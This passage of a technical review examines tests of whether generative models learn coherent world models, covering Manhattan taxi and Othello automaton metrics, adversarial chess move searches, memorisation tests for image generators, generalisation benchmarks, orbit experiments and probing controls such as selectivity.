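| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

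A shortest-path ride averages about 39 moves, so when detours are forced at 1% of moves, about two thirds of rides contain none. About the same share of rides stayed valid, which suggests that a single detour was often enough to make a ride invalid. No shortest path contains a detour, so after one the network has to continue from a sequence that could not appear in its training data. Random walks contain many unnecessary turns, and the network trained on them produced valid rides far more often when detours were forced.

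### Othello games and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two Othello networks from Li and colleagues, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games of random legal moves. Earlier checks had found little difference between the two. The championship network had a compression score of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, while the synthetic network scored 0.98 and 1.00. When random detours were introduced at 10% of moves, the championship network's games stayed legal 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the synthetic network.

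The synthetic network's scores are good evidence that its outputs depend on the board and not on the moves that led to it, but they cover a limited range of boards. To find two histories with the same board, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards reached in at least two games. Random games diverge quickly, so most of these boards must come from the opening.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. The state is the set of arrangements still possible given the statements so far. "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave only the order A, B, C, and so do "B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3". Given either pair, a model should answer that A could be two seats away from C. They couldn't access the probabilities inside commercial models, so they asked the models in words whether a further statement was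 possible and tried five statements per state.

GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements allowed only one arrangement, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. Vafa and colleagues write that no model exceeded 40% on compression, but their table gives 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B, the highest score of the eight models. All eight scored below 0.60 on distinction recall. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

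### Newer language models

Later work mostly tests language models by asking them for the hidden state directly or by setting a task that depends on it. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that large language models did worse than simple statistics of which symbols follow which, even on random automata with only three states. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, on layouts of states they had to infer from a random walk in the prompt. These two models did better than open-weight models, especially when the states lay along a line, and extra guidance about the layout improved their results further.

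The most recent evidence comes from *Grid-Bench* (2026), in which a model receives the complete initial state of a simulated world and a list of events, and must then give the complete state after those events. All six models could repeat the initial state almost perfectly, but GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 95% after one event to 13% after 64.

The scoring is strict, because one wrong detail makes the whole answer wrong. A constant 3% chance of error at each event would cause a similar decline, since $0.97^{64}\approx 0.14$. A score of 13% is therefore compatible with a model that updates the state correctly most of the time. Every model also sometimes gave the correct state for a longer history despite getting a shorter part of the same history wrong in a separate query, so the errors don't simply accumulate.

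*EnvSimBench* (2026) separates events that change the state from events that leave it unchanged. With reasoning switched on, seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the resulting configuration correctly in 99–100% of cases when nothing changed, but in only 19–25% when something did. An average over both kinds of event would hide this gap, much as an average over all boards in cumulative Connect-4 hides the fact that the random model has no information about the board.

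Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* that tests such as the taxi experiment examine only a fixed representation learned from a large dataset, while human intelligence depends on building new models quickly through interaction. They propose games with unfamiliar rules that the player has to discover. These games would measure how well a system learns a new mechanism, not whether a trained generator already contains one.

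### Reasons for a low score

The scores depend heavily on $\varepsilon$. If a legal turn has probability 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after another, the compression test counts the difference as an error at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, although the two predictions are nearly the same. Lowering the threshold makes the network accept more continuations, which tends to raise compression but eventually drives recall toward zero. At $\varepsilon = 0$ every network would accept every continuation, like the random model in cumulative Connect-4.

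For the random-walk taxi network, Vafa and colleagues found a compression score of 0.16 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.99 at $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 at the lower threshold. They conclude that the network's world model is incoherent at every threshold. No threshold gave perfect scores, but at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ the network had a compression score of 0.79, distinction precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.97, which is much better than the 0.50 in the main results suggests.

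The compression test is also very sensitive to rare errors. Thirty continuations of 85 moves contain 2,550 moves, and a single rejected move fails the pair. A network that made such an error at random on one move in 4,000 would fail almost half of all pairs.

The distinction test has a different problem when the training data contain only some of the legal moves. A network that matched the shortest-path data perfectly would give almost no probability to a legal turn away from the destination. The test counts that turn as rejected, so it can penalise a network for learning drivers' habits as well as the streets. Championship Othello data raise the same problem, because good players avoid many legal moves. The problem affects the compression test less, because the same habits should apply after either history. However, Vafa and colleagues generated the taxi histories by random walks, and a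 network trained on shortest paths had seen few like them.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) give the most detailed criticism in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined 146 pairs of routes in the random-walk taxi network, with both routes in each pair ending at the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test, they could read the correct intersection from the network's activations at the end of both routes. The failures therefore arose later, during the continuation.

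To check this, Beckmann and colleagues took two 12-move routes to each of 60 intersections and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was 1 to 4 moves away and 0.167 when it was 61 to 99 moves away. Illegal moves in the continuations rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. The routes into each intersection stayed the same, so a failure to recognise that they led to the same place can't explain the drop in the score.

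The destination was typically 9 moves from the start in training, but 32 in the rides used to reconstruct the map. Positions where a ride was already long but still far from its destination made up 0.1% of the training distribution. Beckmann and colleagues generated new rides with similarly distant destinations, and there such positions made up 5.4% of the total but accounted for 57.4% of the moves onto streets that don't exist. The network's errors are therefore concentrated in conditions that were rare in training, whereas the noise control for the reconstructed map placed errors at random.

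Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map". This still holds for the networks' outputs, which matters to someone who needs directions across the whole of Manhattan, but the compression score doesn't establish it for what the random-walk network represents. The evidence of a hidden state is weaker for the shortest-path network. Using the same readout, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the current intersection at only 12.7% of intersections, compared with 99.6% for random walks, although the trained probe used by Vafa and colleagues did much better.

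High compression scores can also mislead, because a network can produce the same wrong continuations after two different histories. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network through training and found a compression score of 0.404 at an early stage, when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on the map.

Experiments with other training methods show that compression scores and performance on detours are only loosely connected. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, repeated the random-walk experiment with six passes through the data instead of one. A standard network reached a compression score of 0.65 and completed 85% of rides with detours at 75% of moves. Their own method, NextLat, which also trains the network to predict its next internal state, reached 0.71 and 95%, and the false streets in its reconstructed map were sparse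 and mostly local. But JTP, which trains the network to predict several moves ahead, scored only 0.32 on compression and still completed 87% of rides.

Vafa and colleagues had taken the agreement between their scores and the detour results as support for the scores, but the JTP network is a counterexample to that agreement. Compression and distinction can also trade off against each other. On the same taxi data, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training to predict several moves at once slightly reduced distinction precision.

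### Attacks that need no threshold

Both tests require a known automaton, which nobody has for English prose or street photographs. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that the researchers needed test beds where they knew the world model. The method in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) needs only a way to list the legal moves after any history, however complicated the process behind them, and uses no threshold.

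They call a network *sound* if its chosen next move is legal after every legal history. Soundness is weaker than recovery, since a sound network may ignore most legal moves. They settle for it because learning exactly the right set of sequences from examples is impossible in general, even for finite automata. A single illegal move disproves soundness, so they search for a legal history after which the network chooses one.

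Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks on chess games and let an attacker play white against each. The attacker makes only legal moves and succeeds if the network replies with an illegal one. The strongest attack looks one move ahead and picks the legal move that leads the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. They ran every attack from 1,000 openings.

None of the networks was sound. The networks trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games, but the strongest attack succeeded in 97% of games against a network trained in the standard way on 10 million random games. Random legal moves succeeded in 67% of games against the same network, and the adversarial detours of Vafa and colleagues in 52%. Surviving these detours is therefore weaker evidence than the word "adversarial" suggests.

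A network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess seemed more robust, as the strongest attack succeeded in fewer than 40% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this network usually stayed in familiar positions because it had learned to play sensible moves. They started new games with 60 random legal moves, which produced positions unlike those in human play, and the same attack then succeeded in 86% of games.

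## Testing on withheld data and conditions

The tests so far required an evaluator who could at least list the legal moves. An evaluator without such a list can still withhold some data from training and test the model on it. Withholding individual items shows whether the model copies. Testing it on new combinations of familiar properties is harder, and testing it on properties outside the training range is harder still. The most demanding test is a new task that depends on the same mechanism.

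### Copying training items

If a generated image is almost identical to a training image, the model has probably copied it. Researchers usually search for copies with a similarity score, such as the distance in pixels to the nearest training image, and count the generated images that pass a threshold. Majhi and Bagchi (2026) object in *The Null Is the Hard Part* that such a count has no error rate. Some generated images will land near training images by chance, especially when the data contain many similar pictures, and researchers can't tell from the count how many did.

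Held-out images provide a comparison, since they come from the same source but played no part in training. Meehan and colleagues built a test on this comparison in 2020. Let $d$ be the distance from an image to its nearest training image, and pick one generated and one held-out image at random. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that a statistical test tries to disprove, is that either image is equally likely to be the nearer one:

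$$P\big(d(\text{generated}) < d(\text{held-out})\big) = \tfrac12.$$

A model that matches the distribution of the data satisfies this equation. If generated images tend to be nearer, the test reports copying.

A model can fail this test without access to the training set. Suppose the data follow a bell curve and the model samples from a narrower bell curve with the same centre. Its samples bunch in the middle, where most of the training points are, so they lie nearer to the training points than a typical held-out point does. For the same reason, they also lie nearer to the held-out points. Majhi and Bagchi tried this with 200 training and 200 held-out points from a ten-dimensional Gaussian and a model with 0.7 times the standard deviation. The older test's score was −9.8, although it should rarely fall below −2 when the test's null hypothesis is true.

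They instead test whether the model favours the particular images in its training set. They pool those images with an equal number of held-out images, then repeatedly relabel the pool at random, so that different images count as "training" each time. If the model doesn't favour the images it was trained on, the true labels should not stand out from the random ones.

In a small example, images A, B and C are used for training, and D, E and F are held out. The table shows how many generated images are near-duplicates of each one, for a model that copies and for a model that merely concentrates on typical images.

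| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Concentrated model | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The score is the number of near-duplicates of images labelled training minus the number of near-duplicates of images labelled held-out. The copying model scores 9 − 1 = 8. There are 20 ways to label three of the six images as training, and only the true labelling scores as high as 8, so the p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. The concentrated model scores 5 − 5 = 0. Sixteen of the 20 labellings score at least 0, so the p-value is 16/20 = 0.8, which is no evidence of copying.

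With hundreds of images there are too many choices to list, so the tester draws $B$ of them at random and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{relabellings that score at least as high as the true labels}\}}{1+B}.$$

The test is exact for any score and sample size, so if the model is not biased toward its own training images, $p$ falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. In the Gaussian experiment, the narrow model had $p=0.91$, while a model that took a fifth of its samples from the training set had $p=0.0005$.

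This guarantee requires randomly splitting a single pool of images into training and held-out halves. No such split exists for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, so Majhi and Bagchi had to use training images that it had not memorised as the comparison. One of their scores suggests that the two sets did not match.

They also tested 29 small image generators whose copies they could count directly. Four generators copied in at least a fifth of their samples, 24 copied almost nothing, and one was borderline. Every method flagged the four, but the older test also flagged 10 of the 24. Under relabelling, a score based on whether each sample's nearest real image is a training image flagged 7 of the 24, and a count of near-duplicates flagged none. An overfitted model does produce samples that tend to be closer to its training images than to other real images, so the 7 are not false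 alarms in the statistical sense. But samples can be closer to training images without being copies, so the choice of score matters as much as the choice of null hypothesis.

The amount of copying depended heavily on the size of the training set. A model trained on 200 images copied in 401 of 500 samples, and one trained on 500 images copied in 103. Two models trained on 1,000 images copied in 2 and 6. Training on 1,000 images for three times as long raised the number to 24, so finding little copying after a short training run does not rule out more after a longer one.

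A model can copy the layout of a training image without matching its pixels. Majhi and Bagchi gave Stable Diffusion prompts known to trigger memorised pictures, and only 39 of the 1,826 results were near-duplicates in pixels. Most of the memorisation was of layouts. To detect it, they used a similarity score designed for recognising altered copies. However, an image generated from a caption resembles the original partly because the caption describes the original, which confounds the score. When they ranked each original against random images, they got 596 false discoveries among 2,365 images that the model had not memorised. When they instead compared each memorised image with non-memorised images whose captions the model had also been given, they could certify 36 of 61 memorised images at a false-discovery rate of 5%.

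A model that fails a copying test has stored particular items, but it may still have learned something more general about the rest. Passing the test supports little beyond claim 1, since the narrow Gaussian model passes even though its distribution is wrong.

Copying also complicates every other check in this section, because an evaluator has to know that the withheld material was absent from training. Removing duplicates isn't always enough, since a test image can be new to a model and still follow a template (a layout shared by many training images) that the model has memorised. Stable Diffusion 2 copies such templates. When Majhi and Bagchi looked for copies of the specific image behind each prompt, they certified no copies, but 1,184 of the 1,576 generated images copied some image on their list of candidates.

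### Familiar values in new combinations

Brugada syndrome is a rare heart disorder that doctors mostly see in people in their thirties and forties, but it can occur in childhood. A model that generates heart recordings would be more useful if it could show the disorder at ages missing from its data. To do so, it would have to separate the signs of the disorder from the signs of age. *Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* (2025) uses this as its motivating example, though its experiments are on simpler images.

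Most of them use handwritten digits. In the balanced dataset, half of the images of each digit are green and half are red. In the skewed dataset, every 1 is green and every other digit is red. The researchers trained one model on each dataset, using only the images, and generated 1,000 new images from each model. They then used separate classifiers to identify the digit and colour in every generated image. For each digit, let $p_u$ be the share of green images from the balanced model and $p_r$ the share from the skewed one. The researchers tested whether the two shares differ by calculating

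$$z = \frac{p_r - p_u}{\sqrt{p_u(1-p_u)/M}}, \qquad M = 1000.$$

They counted a factor as learned if the difference was not significant. On this view, a model that had learned colour as a separate property would also generate green 2s and red 1s.

Few models passed. A generative adversarial network trained on the skewed data made 87% of its 1s green, but only about 1% of its other digits. When trained on the balanced data, it made 35% of its 1s green. Other tests used changes to the strokes, such as thickening or breaks, and photographs in which all Volkswagens were white and all Toyotas black. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, failed every digit test. Variational autoencoders, which compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them, failed less often.

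The formula overstates the certainty of these results because it uses all 1,000 images as $M$, but with ten digits only about 100 of them will be 1s. Setting $M$ to 100 lowers $z$ for the green 1s from about 34 to about 11. That is still far too large to be chance, but a borderline result might no longer be significant.

A more serious problem is that a failure is hard to interpret. A model that generates only green 1s and only red versions of the other digits has matched the skewed data perfectly. The study acknowledges this and says it aims to measure a different ability. But the images contain no evidence that colour and digit can vary separately, so as far as they show, being green could be part of being a 1, just as having a vertical stroke is. A network that fails the test might also represent colour and shape separately and have learned, correctly, that they go together in its data.

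Withholding less data would make a failure more informative. Suppose the training data included both colours for every digit except 2, which was always red. The other nine digits would show that colour varies independently of the digit. If the model accepted descriptions as input, the evaluator could ask for a green 2. If the model still produced a red one, the rarity of green 2s would no longer explain it.

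Success with a new pairing of colour and digit would show that the model can set the two properties separately, but not that it has learned a law connecting them. Neither property affects the other, so the model only has to draw a familiar shape in a familiar colour. But a car's speed and the road's grip together determine its stopping distance, so a new combination of those is a better test of whether a model has learned how they interact.

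### Values beyond the training range

A model may correctly predict the result of even a new combination of interacting factors without having learned the correct law. Wang and colleagues argue that a counterfactual test is informative only if the tested value lies outside that variable's range in the training data. Suppose a model was trained on gravity between 5 and 15 and friction between 0 and 0.5. A question about gravity of 10.3 tests interpolation, and one about gravity of 6 with friction of 0.4 tests composition if that pair is missing from the data. Only a value outside the training range, such as gravity of 20, tests whether the model has learned the right law for gravity.

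For example, a pendulum of length $L$ takes $T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$ seconds to swing back and forth when the swings are small. Suppose a model trains on lengths between 0.9 and 1.1 metres and learns the straight line $T = 1.003 + 1.003L$ instead of this formula.

| Length (m) | True period (s) | Straight line (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.104 | 2.106 | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 2.198 | 2.207 | 0.4% |
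| 4.0 | 4.012 | 5.015 | 25% |

The withheld length has to be far enough from the training data for the plausible alternatives to give clearly different answers. Lengths of 1.05 or 1.2 metres would hardly distinguish the line from the law, even though 1.2 metres is outside the training range. If the true law were a straight line, even a correct answer at 4 metres would be weak evidence, because a network that only continued the trend would also be right.

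Wang and colleagues' criterion is a little too strict, because precise enough measurements inside the range can also separate two laws. In one of their own experiments, for example, they simulated a fluid in which a force grows with the square of the water's height, and compared a model that could learn a curve with one restricted to a straight line. The line was close to the curve over the heights in the data. The straight-line model's errors were 2 to 17 times as large as the other model's for a withheld change in gravity, but it was also clearly worse at ordinary next-step prediction.

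A model can fail outside the range for several reasons. According to the support argument, the training data may not have determined the answer, in which case the failure is not a fault in how the model used its data. The network may also be too small, or the task impossible. A control with the missing information built in, like the one Wang and colleagues used for the power law, can rule out these last two causes.

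### Changed conditions in generated video

Outsiders rarely know which speeds, weights and surfaces a commercial video generator was trained on, so they can't be sure that a test value lies outside that range. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether changing one condition produces the right change in the video, whether the condition is inside or outside the training range. The paper cites a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues, among others, for the point that how realistic a video looks is a poor guide to whether its physics is correct.

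The benchmark has 319 pairs of prompts. Each pair starts from one real photograph, which comes from a collection of driving scenes or robot-arm recordings and shows the moment just before something happens. The two prompts differ in only one respect, such as whether a car accelerates gently or as hard as it can, and neither mentions the result. The model generates a video for each prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model that can process video, then judges each video alone and the two together. Its judgements matched those of humans 82% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

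The paired score averages four checks: whether the two actions differ as described, the motion separates in a physically sensible way, the background stays the same, and the final outcomes differ in the right direction. Grok Imagine scored highest of the nine models, at 51.7%, followed by Veo 3.1 at 50.9%. The four open-source models averaged 27.8%.

These averages are generous, because a model that returned the same video twice would do well on the background check. For example, Cosmos-Predict2 scored 73.0% on background but only 14.7% on outcome. The outcome check alone is closer to the question of mechanism, and no model exceeded 45.1% on it. The results across all nine models varied widely with the condition that changed:

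| Changed condition | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| Force or extent of an action | 40.4% |
| Position of an action | 30.9% |
| Material | 23.9% |
| Obstacles | 15.5% |
| Timing | 15.3% |
| Surface friction | 14.2% |

Cai and colleagues note that friction is arguably no harder to simulate than force, and suggest that the models respond mainly to conditions with obvious visual effects. Object mass had the lowest score among the narrower categories, at 7.4%. A light cup and a heavy block can look the same in the opening photograph, so the model has to infer the difference in motion from a word in the prompt.

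Few pairs show the failure that Cai and colleagues emphasise, in which each video looks fine alone and only the comparison reveals the problem. Both videos passed every individual check in 314 pairs, and about 26 of these (8.3%) had the wrong outcome. Across all 2,871 pairs (nine models with 319 prompts each), the average outcome score implies roughly 2,160 wrong outcomes. In nearly all of these, therefore, the judge could detect a fault in at least one video without a comparison, such as an action that did not follow the prompt.

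Describing the test conditions in a prompt makes failures harder to attribute. A model that shows moderate braking when the prompt describes hard braking may have misinterpreted the words even if it has learned how hard braking affects a car. Success would also be limited evidence that the model has learned a physical law, because hard braking and icy roads are common conditions, and the training data may include many examples of both.

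### Learning a new task from a few examples

We can also test what a model has learned by teaching it something new and looking at how it generalises. A small set of examples always fits many rules, and a model's tendency to prefer some of those rules over others is its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues test this bias with their *inductive bias probe*. If a network has learned to treat a list of Othello moves as a board, then after a few labelled examples it should give the same label to different lists that lead to the same board.

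One of Vafa and colleagues' test cases is a walker on a line with five positions. The training data contain only its steps (left, right or stay). From position 1, the sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. They gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences. They then recorded the labels it predicted for other sequences. They did this 100 times, with new random labels and a fresh copy each time.

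Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state after sequence $x$, and $\hat m(x)$ the label that the fine-tuned network predicts. The two scores are

$$\text{respect} = P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{distinction} = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

Two different positions get the same random label about half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

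A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, always produced a legal next step for the walker but scored only 0.48 for respect and 0.68 for distinction. An older design called an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same network without previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made it more likely to generalise by board.

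Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group different boards that allow the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to predict the whole board, its prediction was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. Grouping boards this way is enough to predict legal moves if the network rereads the whole game before each prediction.

### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

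In the same study's orbit experiment, a network predicted planetary positions accurately but later predicted forces badly. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new ones, its predictions of position had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

They then fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks, each of which depended on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. To get force predictions from it, they gave it the true force at only 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, on its predictions. Under Newton's law, $F \propto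 m_1m_2/r^2$, but for one sample of solar systems the search returned $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance $r$.

Too few examples could also cause such a failure. To check this, Vafa and colleagues gave the same kind of examples to a method that was also given the true masses, positions and velocities. This method predicted the forces well, and the formula search recovered Newton's law from its predictions. So there were enough examples for a learner that already had the right variables in a convenient form, but a network that stored them in a less convenient form might have needed more.

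In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) reply that fine-tuning damages what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and found that fine-tuning changed the network's deeper layers. It reduced error by shifting the network's reliance from quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, to constants such as mass. When they instead left the network unchanged and trained only a linear readout of its activations, they recovered inverse-square behaviour, with correlations above 0.90 in conditions outside the training range, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning.

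Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had learned before the test, because the network may learn during the test itself. In a simulated supernova, Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning produced accurate results from networks that had never learned to predict the supernova properly.

In one of their fluid simulations, the readout's target was the total internal energy, which is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the whole fluid. Pressure was one of the network's inputs, so finding this quantity in the activations is little evidence that the network learned a law. Even a good readout would not contradict the original orbit result, because the network may encode something close to the force without using it during fine-tuning.

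*From Kepler to Newton* disputes that the original network had what it needed to calculate forces. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random initial code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. A linear readout of the learned codes recovered position with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. With positions this imprecise, the network could not calculate accurate distances or forces.

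Using continuous coordinates solved this problem, but small errors then accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, but it still did not arrive at Newton's law. When it could use the previous 100 positions, its activations encoded the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two positions, the pattern reversed, and the $R^2$ for force rose to about 0.999.

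Two positions are enough because Newton's law determines acceleration, which is the change in velocity. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2, \qquad \vec a_t = -GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{\lVert\vec r_t\rVert^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network that predicts accurately from two positions has therefore more or less calculated the acceleration, so finding the force in its activations is not very surprising. The researchers also chose a context of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law. If they had chosen by accuracy, they would have picked the wrong network, because the one with 100 positions made better long-range predictions.

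The result is also narrower than Newton's law. Every orbit in the new dataset had the same value of $GM$, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on the sun's mass. The evidence comes from readouts of activations, so it doesn't show whether this network would do better than the original when fine-tuned on forces.

The two replies also differ on what counts as finding the force. The correlation of 0.90 that Internò and colleagues report corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.81, if it is an ordinary linear correlation. *From Kepler to Newton* treats an $R^2$ of 0.9 as only partial success and attributes it to a network that works with ellipses. A network can apparently encode something close to the force without using it to predict orbits.

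*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) keeps the original style of training, in which the network predicts the next coordinates as if they were words, and adds physical information to it. Training the network to also output angular momentum improved its forecasts, even though it did not use that output when generating orbits. Building in the relative positions of the bodies also helped. Some of the gains in predicting the direction of the force carried over to orbits with a different shape or a star of a different mass. But the force always points towards the star, whatever the star's mass, so the network could predict the direction correctly without having learned how gravity depends on mass or distance.

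## Reading factors out of a model's activations

The linear readouts in the orbit experiments are probes, small models that predict a factor from a network's activations. A probe's score depends on the input, the network and the probe itself, so a high score alone doesn't show that the network computed the factor. Researchers have developed several controls to separate these contributions.

### How to train and score a probe

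Suppose we want to know whether ELMo, a language model from 2018, encodes parts of speech.

1. Run ELMo on sentences that already have a tag, such as "noun" or "verb", on every word. Record the activations $h$ for each word at one layer, without changing ELMo's weights.
2. Pair each $h$ with the word's tag.
3. Train the probe to predict the tag from $h$.
4. Score the probe on sentences that were not part of its training, using accuracy for categories or $R^2$ for quantities.

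The simplest common choice is a linear probe:

$$p(\text{tag}\mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah+b).$$

Each row of the matrix $A$ gives a score for one tag, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. ELMo's layers have 1,024 activations per word, and the standard dataset has 45 tags, so this probe has about 46,000 weights. A non-linear probe adds a hidden layer,

$$p(\text{tag}\mid h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_2\max(0, W_1h)\big),$$

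and with 1,000 hidden units it has about 1.07 million.

A probe with a hidden layer can find factors that a linear probe would miss. Suppose one activation $a$ in an Othello network is 1 if the disc on E6 is black and 0 if it is white, and another, $b$, is 1 if it is black's turn and 0 if it is white's. The disc belongs to the player whose turn it is when $a=b$. No linear probe can get all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ right, but a probe with two hidden units can compute $\max(0,a-b)+\max(0,b-a)$, which is 0 when $a$ and $b$ are equal and 1 when they differ. But the probe makes this comparison itself, and the network may never have done so.

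Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviews arguments for simple probes, which are less able to compute the factor themselves, and for complex ones, which best estimate how much information the activations contain. That estimate is of limited use here, because a network can make a factor easier to read but can't add information about its input. A powerful enough probe would therefore predict the factor at least as well from the raw input as from any layer.

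### The raw input and untrained networks

A probe for parts of speech can do well by learning each word's usual tag. "The" is always an article, and only words such as "run" require context. One control is therefore to train the same probe on the input. For ELMo, researchers usually use the network's lowest layer in place of raw text. This layer turns each word into a vector, called an embedding, without regard to the words around it.

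Another control is to train the probe on an untrained network. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) kept ELMo's trained embeddings and put random weights in all the layers above. The table shows the accuracy of the same type of probe in each case.

| Factor | Embeddings | Random layers | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
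| Grammatical link between two words | 80.9% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Role in an event, such as agent | 81.1% | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Relation in meaning between two nouns | 55.8% | 69.1% | 75.2% |

Random layers help because they mix information from neighbouring words into each word's activations, and the probe can learn to use it. They account for 4.4 of the 6.5 percentage points that the trained layer gains over the embeddings when the probe predicts parts of speech, but only 1.7 of 10.5 points when it predicts the type of phrase. Without the random layers for comparison, someone might have credited both gains entirely to what ELMo learned about context.

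### Random labels and selectivity

A probe with a million weights could also memorise a tag for every word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this capacity by drawing a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and applying it to every occurrence of that word. "Run" might become an adjective everywhere. They then train the same type of probe on the random tags. These have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They define

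$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}.$$

On ELMo's first layer above the embeddings, they found:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags, but it is far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers the probe's accuracy and makes it much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, switches off random units during training. It left the selectivity of the 1,000-unit probe at 4.1.

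Non-linear probes are sometimes a better choice than linear ones. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on ELMo, non-linear probes were more accurate at finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, even after being tuned for selectivity. ELMo's activations therefore contain some information about sentence structure that the simplest probe tested couldn't extract.

Selectivity is harder to interpret when comparing networks. A linear probe predicted real tags with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's embeddings, and with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the trained layer relies less on word identity. Only 0.3 points of the 10.8-point difference in selectivity come from better performance on real tags. The other 10.5 points arise because random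 tags are harder to learn from the trained layer. A layer can therefore become more selective just by preserving less about word identity, without encoding grammar any better. This weakens the broader claim in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that high selectivity means the activations genuinely encode the property.

The control task has other critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be both a noun and a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, which makes the task unlike real language. It proposes replacing random labels with a *control function* $c$, which changes the activations, and measuring

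$$G = I(z;h) - I(z;c(h)).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and $z$ is the factor. If $c$ removes everything except the word's identity, $G$ measures how much the context adds. Belinkov cites later work that found the two approaches almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether it is always the probe that memorises random tags. Its method, which prompts the language model for the answer, scored 74.48% on random tags. It therefore had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper ranked it best. If the model itself helps to learn the random tags, we can infer little about the probe from a low selectivity score.

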